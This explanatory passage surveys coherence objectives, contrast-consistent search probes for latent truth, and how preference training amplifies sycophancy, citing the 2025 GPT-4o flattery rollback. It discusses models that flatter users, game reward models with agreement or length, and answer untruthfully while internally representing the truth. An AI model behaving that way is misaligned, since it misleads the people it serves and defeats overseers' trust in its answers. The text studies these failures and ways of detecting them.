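The penalty is also small. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so removing a contradiction raises the score no more than a gain of 0.04 in total log-probability would. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search for labels also repairs contradictory pairs directly.

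### Coherence as description length

Coherence can also be read as a measure of compression. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely messages, using about −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p. The negative of coherence is therefore the number of bits needed to write down the whole set of answers with a code based on the prior. Mayo with mayo takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51 bits.

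For 100 true-or-false labels with no pattern that the prior can detect, the description takes 100 bits. If the prior assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, it takes about 15 bits. Qiu and colleagues argue that favouring short descriptions pushes a model towards general principles and away from a collection of unrelated answers, since a principle that explains many answers only has to be described once. Favouring short descriptions also explains the degenerate solution of making all the labels identical, because such a list is the easiest to compress.

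### Finding a coherent set with Gibbs sampling

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 claims true or false, which is too many to score, so Qiu and colleagues search with Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It starts from any set of answers and picks one question at random. It deletes that question's answer, gives the prior all the other questions and answers, and draws a new answer from the prior's probabilities. It then repeats the process with the updated set. A setting called β controls how strongly the draws favour likely answers. At β = 1, the method uses the prior's probabilities unchanged. At higher values, it raises each probability to the power β and rescales them to sum to 1.

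The sauces show how this works if we change the table slightly. With the zeros in the table, a search that starts at mustard and ketchup can never reach mayo, so we give each combination of mayo with a different sauce a probability of 0.01 and lower each of the four combinations without mayo to 0.165. The search starts at mustard and ketchup and picks the burger question. Given ketchup, the probability of mayo on the burger is 0.01/0.34, or about 3%, so the search usually stays among the other sauces. But if it draws mayo and next picks the fries question, it moves to mayo with mayo 94% of the time, and then it tends to stay there.

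In the long run, the search visits each set of answers in proportion to 2 raised to the power βχ. At β = 1, it spends 30% of its time with mayo for both the burger and the fries, and at β = 4 it spends 73%. The proof of these long-run proportions is standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the search reaches them quickly. At β = 4, the chance of drawing mayo for the burger while the fries have ketchup falls to about 1 in 148,000, so the search can stay on the wrong set of answers for a very long time. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend moderate values of β.

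A coherent result may not be useful. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The emotional answers changed little, but the science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model ended up calling it "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe this example as lightly cherry-picked. Two other set-ups gave results in the same direction, but less consistently.

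This suggests that joint predictability can reward a consistent character as well as consistent claims, which matters for sycophancy. A rule that compares the two flattering answers about MSG would detect the contradiction. But a prior trained on many conversations with flatterers might assign the pair a fairly high probability, since a speaker who agreed with the first user will probably agree with the second.

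### Links to debate and bootstrapping

Qiu and colleagues claim that several existing ways of improving a model without new labels are versions of this search. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue about a claim, one answering "why is this claim correct?" and the other "why is it incorrect?" Each reply is a new answer sampled given the other side's argument, just as in Gibbs sampling with two questions.

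The match is exact only if the two sides take turns. The proof by Qiu and colleagues does not apply to the procedure they write out, although they state that it does. In that procedure, both sides reply at the same time to each other's previous argument, so each reply addresses an argument that the other side has just replaced. If the two sauce questions were updated this way at β = 1, the answers would end up independent, and both would be mayo only about 10% of the time instead of 30%. This version of debate also has no judge, so it covers how the arguments develop but not how the winner is decided.

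The link to bootstrapping is looser. In the simple version that Qiu and colleagues analyse, a model answers questions one after another, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. At β = 1, this samples sets of answers with exactly their prior probabilities, so it does not favour the most coherent set. At higher values of β, Gibbs sampling does favour that set, and the two methods give different results. For example, a bootstrapping model that always took the most likely answer would start with mustard or another sauce for the burger and could never arrive at mayo with mayo.

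### What the optimality theorem proves

None of this explains why coherent answers should be accurate. Qiu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, for a developer who has correct labels for N questions and wants answers to many more. A large model can fit the N labels perfectly and still do badly on the rest, and the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for complexity. Here, the penalty for a set of answers that takes L bits to describe is

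√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of every possible set on the labelled questions is at once within this amount of its accuracy on all questions. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits and 15 points for one that takes 20.

The main theorem is about which prior to use. If the developer picks the answers that maximize accuracy on the labelled questions minus the penalty, the theorem gives a lower bound on how accurate those answers will be. The bound falls as H(Q) + KL(Q‖P) rises, where Q is the distribution that the correct answers come from and P is the prior. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which does not depend on the prior. (The published formula gives H(Q) the opposite sign from the proof, but this doesn't change which prior is best.) KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits it takes to describe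 answers from Q with a code designed for P instead of Q. The bound is therefore highest for the prior closest to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available.

Qiu and colleagues caution that the method with the highest lower bound may not be the most accurate in practice. Anyone can take a valid bound, subtract something from it and find a method that is optimal for the weaker bound. A method with the best worst case can also do worse than others on typical cases. Qiu and colleagues have not compared coherence with other penalties using the same amount of computation, and they do not claim that it would do better.

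The theorem also requires δ to be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, log₂(1/δ) might have to be around 1,000. The bound is then negative, and therefore uninformative, unless the developer has more than 2,000 labels.

Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem covers a method that uses labelled questions, while the search described above maximizes coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two are nearly equivalent because the prior already incorporates its own training examples, and they give a heuristic argument for this.

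They also discuss the worry that the most coherent set of answers could be a conspiracy theory. They reply that the prior has learned many facts, so most false systems of belief take many bits to describe. This argument requires the true answers to take fewer bits together than an average set drawn from the prior, although each need not be the likeliest answer on its own. With the original sauce table, an average set takes 2.28 bits. If the truth is mayo with mayo, at 1.74 bits, the condition holds, and the most coherent set is the true one. If the truth is mustard with ketchup, at 2.51 bits, the condition fails, and the most coherent set is wrong. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the most coherent set is true, because a false set may take even fewer bits. Whether maximizing coherence leads a model towards the truth therefore depends on what the prior has learned.

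### A test on school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues tried the search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with the 1-billion-weight model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They ran it with 100 random seeds, without changing the model's weights. Each run used 100 problems and 40 rounds. To save computation, they replaced several answers at a time instead of one. In each round of the most successful version, they kept a random 25 answers as examples in the prompt and drew new answers to the other 75 problems.

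Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Keeping more answers gave smaller gains, down to 2.9 percentage points when 85 were kept. When the researchers drew every new answer using only the current examples, the answers in some runs narrowed to a few repetitive types (mode collapse), and results varied much more between seeds. They fixed most of this by giving each new answer a 50% chance of coming from the starting prompt instead.

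They also report an average peak of 45.9%, but this figure averages the best round of each run. A developer without an answer key could not identify that round, and picking the best of 40 noisy results overstates the peak. A rerun with 200 other problems is more informative. Accuracy on those problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the improvement was not confined to the problems in the search.

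It is less clear that coherence caused the improvement. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the model could already solve many of these problems, and the search may mainly have brought out that ability. Part of the gain may also come from having solved examples in the prompt, whether or not they are correct. Qiu and colleagues did not test the model with a fixed set of its own first attempts in the prompt, which would have separated this effect from that of the search. They also tracked accuracy but not coherence, and they used an instruction-tuned model, although their theory favours a prior close to the original data.

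### Making matching answers equal

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) prove a different kind of guarantee in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They use "coherence" to mean that a model gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent questions. This is the invariance rule from the previous section, not a joint log-probability. Their method, coherence projection, replaces a model with the closest model that obeys the rule.

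Suppose a model gives "MSG is safe" a probability of 0.9 when the user agrees and 0.3 when the user disagrees, and that both prompts are equally common. If squared error measures closeness, the projection gives 0.6 to both users. If the ideal answer is 0.8 for both, the average squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.04. If the ideal answer is 0.1, it falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The improvement is 0.09 in both cases, which is the squared distance that each answer moved. This is Pythagoras' theorem, which already had a known version for Bregman divergences, a broad class of distance measures that includes KL divergence. Mohri and colleagues apply that version to coherence projection and show that, for these measures in general, the error falls by at least as much as the model moved.

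The guarantee is about distance from the ideal, so the projection can still reduce the share of correct answers. Suppose the ideal probability that MSG is safe is 0.1, meaning MSG is probably harmful. Before the projection, the model's probability of "safe" was below 0.5 for one user and above 0.5 for the other. Afterwards it is above 0.5 for both. The probabilities are closer to the ideal on average, but the model is now wrong for both users instead of one.

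The proof assumes that the ideal model obeys the rule too. This is reasonable when two prompts differ only in the user's hunch about MSG, but not when they differ in whether the user is vegan. Mohri and colleagues show that, with squared error, the projection still helps if the ideal model's squared distance from obeying the rule is less than a quarter of the squared distance that the projection moved the original model. In the MSG example, that limit is 0.0225. If the ideal model gives 0.8 for one user and 0.6 for the other, its squared distance is 0.01, and the projection reduces the average error from 0.05 to 0.02. The proof also assumes that any average of two permitted models is permitted, which is not generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

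A developer who is unsure which distance measure to use might choose the consistent model whose largest distance from the original, across all the candidate measures, is as small as possible. Mohri and colleagues show that this minimax approach can make a model worse. In their counterexample, two equivalent questions have three possible answers. The original model gives answer 1 to the first question and answer 2 to the second, each with certainty, and the minimax solution gives each of those answers a probability of one half on both questions. Suppose the ideal model always gives answer 2, and one of the measures puts a heavy weight M on the probability of answer 2 to the second question. The original model had that probability right, but the minimax solution halves it. By this measure, the distance from the ideal goes from 1 to (3 + M)/8, so it increases whenever M is more than 5 and doubles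 at M = 13.

They also looked for a consistent model that improves on the original under every measure in a family. If the family includes enough weighted versions of squared error, the only candidate is the arithmetic average of the original model's answers, weighted by how common each question is. No such model exists if that average is not a permitted model, or if the family includes a measure that is not jointly convex, meaning that averaging two pairs of distributions can produce a pair that is further apart than the original pairs were on average. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as an improvement before a theorem of this kind can guarantee that an improved model exists.

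## Measuring consistency inside the network

The measures so far use only a model's answers, so they miss anything the answers don't reveal. A model that has learned to please raters could give agreeable answers that are perfectly consistent with each other. Some researchers therefore look for consistency in the network's activations. If the activations represent whether a statement is true, that representation should follow the rules of logic even when the model writes something false.

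The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate people repeats people's mistakes, and that a model trained on ratings may make mistakes raters can't detect. CCS uses neither correct labels nor the model's own answers.

### How contrast-consistent search works

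The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" after it in one text and "No" in the other. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token of each.

The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If one activation averages 5.0 over the "Yes" texts and 3.0 over the "No" texts, a pair with values of 5.4 and 2.6 becomes 0.4 and −0.4.

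CCS then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Call its outputs p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the probe, to minimize the average over all pairs of

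[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is 0 when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this loss 0, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes at least one output towards 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
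| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its answer. The average is 0.85 in the first row, which means yes, and 0.15 in the last row, which means no. Both rows have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They also suggest a method that doesn't need the key. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them should be false, so the claim that both are true should be false too. The side where the probe puts that claim is therefore the "false" side.

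CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five language models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced the two options, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers less accurate without affecting the knowledge stored in the models. They began each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics were on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but that of a CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can recover information missing from a model's answers. However, the absurd answers didn't affect most of the other models, and using correct answers instead had a similar effect on behaviour, so the prompt may just have confused UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues did not test any model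 that was actively lying.

### Why a low loss does not identify knowledge

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features of a language model would be consistent under negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that a great many other features are consistent in this way.

Their argument starts from the fact that the loss depends only on the probe's two outputs, not on whether either answer is correct. A probe could therefore track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. It would output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has a k, and the reverse when it doesn't. The outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too. This probe has the lowest possible loss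 even though its answers depend only on whether the question contains a k. The same construction works for every possible list of yes-or-no answers, and 100 questions have 2¹⁰⁰ such lists. A low loss alone therefore can't show that a probe has found the truth.

A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum is as far from 1 as before, but the answer has flipped. Flipping the outputs for selected questions can therefore turn a probe into one that gives any chosen list of answers with the same loss. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, because the original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If a probe had to give every text the same output, the total loss with the original version would be lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

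Both theorems show only that such probes exist, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Training may never find them. The letter-k probe, for example, has to give opposite outputs to two texts that both contain a k. A weighted sum could follow this rule on new questions only if the activations represented the combination of the letter and the final word. The argument therefore also needs empirical evidence that some feature other than truth is prominent enough in the activations for training to settle on it.

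### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for such features in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For each contrast pair, they randomly chose "Banana" or "Shed" and added it to the end of both texts. CCS had done well on the original reviews, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when these words were added. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points, and a substantial number predicted the added word with 100% accuracy instead.

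Another experiment was closer to sycophancy. The prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review itself.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering earlier examples and explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the answer "company", but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, while still doing well on other topics. Other unsupervised probes mostly classified companies correctly.

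These results don't show that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the film-review experiment, a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. Such a probe would still be useless for judging the review. The effect also varied between models. One mention of Alice's opinion did not mislead probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, so the researchers used five.

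### Replies to the objection

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has so few truth-like features that a researcher could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Checking more logical rules than negation would probably rule out the banana and shed features, but a character's beliefs can obey those rules too.

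*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method designed to remove the distractors instead. It groups similar contrast pairs and normalizes each group separately. If the "Banana" pairs form one group and the "Shed" pairs another, subtracting each group's average removes much of the difference between them. This depends on the pairs being grouped by distractor.

The strongest reply comes from experiments on models trained to give untruthful answers in some contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that probes on the middle layers, fitted in contexts where the model was truthful, also worked well where it was not, whether or not they were trained with labels. A network can therefore represent the truth even when its output is false, and a probe can sometimes find that representation. But the researchers needed correct answers to confirm that the probe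 had found it, so the result does not show that a low loss is enough to confirm this.

In *Discussion*, a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues said they were over 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, and 70% confident that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not.

### What each part of the loss contributes

If CCS worked because of consistency, removing the consistency requirement should greatly reduce its accuracy. Burns and colleagues had already tried a version without it, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most. They applied PCA to the differences between the two texts in each pair and got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

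In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed the consistency and confidence terms of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B. On statements comparing two things, accuracy was 100% both with the full method and without the consistency term, but fell to 66% without the confidence term. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% without the consistency term and 60% without the confidence term.

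The confidence term prevents outputs of 0.5 and also pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem explain why this helps. Suppose the weighted sums for a pair are 0.01 and 0.02 in one direction, and 3.0 and −2.8 in another. The first pair becomes probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.5050, which sum to 1.0075. The second becomes 0.953 and 0.057, which sum to 1.010. The first direction has the lower consistency loss, but only because both of its weighted sums are close to zero. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the weighted sums, which favours the second direction. Their version has an exact solution and performs about as well as CCS without depending on a random starting point.

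Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got a similar result with a probe inspired by the mutual predictability score of Wen and colleagues. The probe did about as well as CCS. They see both methods as ways of finding a wide gap between two groups of examples. On easy datasets the widest gap is often between true and false, because researchers have written pairs of texts that differ in little else. The success of these probes is therefore better evidence about the data than about whether consistency leads to truth.

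### Truth probes since 2025

Networks may learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts. Over a longer period it learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict later words. The researchers also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. Networks would presumably also learn features for other things that the statements in a text have in common, such as the author's politics, since these would help with prediction too.

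Probes trained with labels can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites one by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from Llama-3-8B to classify unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. However, earlier probes of this type failed even on simple negations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting suspicion that those probes had found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

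*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this suspicion by comparing published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. That is hard to explain without something like a general truth feature. But probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one is smaller. Accuracy was 55% for a 70-billion-weight model and 7% for a 13-billion-weight model, whose probe therefore labeled most true statements false and most false statements true.

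A probe can also fail even when the truth is available in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fitted only on cases where a model complies with instructions about how to answer. In those cases, the truth and the prescribed answer carry the same information, so the fit can't show which one the probe has learned.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) extended the Alice test to CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled questions and several prompting methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one right and one wrong solution to each maths problem, and had a character agree with one at random. Adding the character's view hurt performance more than adding punctuation or changing the tense. Given statements by politicians and others, most methods sorted them by political leaning even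 when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

Another weakness is that the original tests of CCS used equal numbers of true and false answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail when the numbers are unequal. In practice, a developer looking for malicious code may have almost nothing but safe examples. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sets of computer command sequences, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), unsupervised methods did poorly even with the balanced set and often did worse with the others.

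Another test mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and many methods labelled the opinions at least as confidently as the maths problems. One method, which repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels, ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct. Combining several probes or adding some labelled easy questions helped in some tests, but not reliably.

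### A secret number that changes

A model can also be inconsistent about something it has never stated. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game. The model sees ten numbers, secretly chooses one and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose it chooses 58 from a list that also includes 84, and says yes when asked whether its number is above 50. If it then switches to 84, it has been inconsistent even though its answer is still true.

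To detect this, the researchers copied the conversation after each turn and asked the model in the copy which number it had selected. They gave each candidate an index from 0 to 9 and, where they could, read the probability of each index. They call this probing, but it measures a hidden output, not activations. The drift rate is how many times the selected number changes, divided by the number of turns.

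GPT-4o changed its number in 43.4% of turns, and at least once in every dialogue, but never contradicted itself in its replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number in every turn, also without a contradiction. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its number in 38.5% of turns and contradicted itself in 81% of dialogues. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek changed its number more often, in 54.3% of turns, but contradicted itself in fewer dialogues, 29%. When the game used named things instead of numbers, GPT-4o changed its choice less often, in 22.6% of turns.

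Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,009 dialogues that contained no contradictions. Their training loss added up, over all turns,

α × KL(Pₜ ‖ P₁) + β × CE,

where P₁ is the model's first distribution over the ten numbers and Pₜ is its distribution at turn t. The KL term penalizes movement away from the first distribution. If the model first gives two numbers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and later gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.84 bits. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model to produce given text, applied here to the answers about which number it had selected.

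| Training | Turns with a change | Dialogues with any change | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |
| KL only | 14.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| CE only | 31.6% | 76.2% | 14.3% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The KL term made the choice much more stable but did not reduce the contradictions. The CE term did nearly the opposite. The reason is unclear, since neither term directly scores the yes-or-no answers. The values in the last two columns are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests the test may have used as few as 21 dialogues, so these figures are rough.

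The drift could also have a simpler cause. The model writes nothing down when it is told to choose, so it may never have chosen. Each time someone asks, it might just name a number that fits its answers so far. The KL term would not necessarily fix this, because a model that gave all ten numbers a probability of 0.1 at every turn would have a penalty of 0 without having chosen anything. Researchers would have to look at the activations to find out whether the model has chosen a number before anyone asks about it.

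### What a probe adds to an answer

A probe might show which of two conflicting answers is wrong, which a consistency rule can't do. If a probe gives "MSG is safe" a score of 0.9 in both of the MSG conversations, that would suggest that the user's opinion changed the model's answer but not its internal representation of the claim. The experiments with models trained to answer untruthfully show that a model's answers can differ from its internal representations in this way.

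The 0.9 could still represent, for example, the evidence about MSG in the training text, the majority opinion or the answer that raters preferred. Raters who like "MSG is safe" will tend to dislike "MSG is not safe", so their approval can be as consistent under negation as the truth is. Training the activations to match across the two conversations would not settle which of these the 0.9 represents either, because any of them could match.

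Testing whether a probe tracks the truth or the answers people like requires questions whose correct answers are known and differ from the answers people like. A probe that passes this test may still fail on questions nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

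## How a consistency objective differs from a reward model

Ordinary preference training starts with two answers to the same prompt. A rater picks the better one, and the developer fits a reward model r that gives each answer a number, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1), or 0.73.

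Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the usual loss for one comparison as −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the winning answer and r_l is the score of the losing one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, fitting never compares answers from different conversations.

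The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The KL term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible π has a simple form: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescale so that the total is 1. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to flatter a user or correct them, and the reward model gives flattery 2 and correction 1. At β = 1 the trained model flatters 73% of the time, and at β = 3 it flatters 95% of the time.

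### The MSG conversations under both objectives

Suppose a reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. When the user thinks MSG is safe, the answer "safe" scores 2.0 and "harmful" scores 0.6. When the user thinks MSG is harmful, "harmful" scores 2.0 and "safe" scores 0.4. The table adds up these invented scores for every pair of answers.

| Answer to the user who thinks it safe | Answer to the user who thinks it harmful | Total reward | φ | Reward + 2φ |
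|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 4.0 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful | Safe | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |

The reward objective adds up separate scores, so training can optimise the answer to each user independently. Both flattering answers get the top reward even though they contradict each other. The consistency objective, the average of φ, penalises that pair.

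No reward model that scores one answer at a time can reproduce φ, however good its raters are. If a pair's score is the sum of its two answers' separate scores, the two contradictory pairs must have the same combined score as the two consistent pairs. Here both combined scores are 5.0. Under φ, the contradictory pairs total −2 and the consistent pairs total 0.

Training with a reward model can still produce consistent answers. If the raters knew the evidence on MSG and always scored the correct answer higher, giving both users that answer would get the highest total score. The answers would then be consistent because they were accurate, but only on questions the raters could judge.

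The last column shows the result of adding φ to the reward with a weight of 2, a method that Pres and colleagues call a soft constraint. Any weight above 1.4 is enough to stop the contradiction. But the trained model then tells both users that MSG is harmful. φ is the same for both consistent pairs of answers, so the outcome depends on the reward model, which gives a higher score to the answer people like more. If MSG is safe, the model is now wrong for both users.

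Researchers have applied the same kind of test to real disputes. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) took posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and found that eight models approved of 42% of the behaviour the forum had condemned. That test uses the forum's verdict as an answer key. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a newer version that presents each conflict from both sides and counts how often a model sides with whoever is asking. Like φ, this scoring compares only the model's own two verdicts. It is a little stricter than logic requires, since both people in a quarrel can be blameless.

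### What each objective misses

| | Reward model | Consistency function |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | One answer to one prompt | A set of answers to related prompts |
| Where its information comes from | Raters' choices, plus the reward model's own pretraining | Rules that someone chose, or the pretraining of the prior |
| What it cannot detect | Contradictions between separate conversations | Errors that all the answers share |
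| How a model can exploit it | Flattery or extra length | Vague answers, identical answers or overconfidence |

The sources of information overlap more than the table shows. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma systematically favour different values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, so a reward model's scores depend partly on its pretraining.

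Pretraining also produces some deference to users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. The claim moved every base model towards the named option. Base models tended to rank sources in the same order as the assistants trained from them, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. Merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the effect was priming. Still, a consistency measure that uses a base model as its prior will inherit whatever deference the base model has.

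The same experiments show a weakness in any φ that compares only final answers. Yao and colleagues separate a model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, from the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. A suggestion with a push of 2 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 5. φ penalises only the model that changed, although the suggestion reduced both leads equally. This matters in practice because training after the base stage made the leads about two to twenty times larger. When the suggestion came before the question, the assistants changed their answers less often than the base models but did not give the suggestion less weight.

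### Evidence that preference training rewards approval

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

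OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A trial that measures whether users like their own conversations misses the same problems as a reward model trained on their ratings. The episode was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that a different reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, so rewards do not always favour it.

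Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and they scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed got a higher average reward than the ones that corrected the error.

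They then had a model write several natural responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. So optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward already has.

In their theory, the effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. With the rewards of 2 and 1 from the earlier example and β = 1, a model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 73% of the time, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%. The theory also explains why balanced data may not help. Preferences can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue, and the reward model then learns to reward agreement itself.

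Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of flattery, so flattery stays at its starting rate. Unlike φ, the penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs are false.

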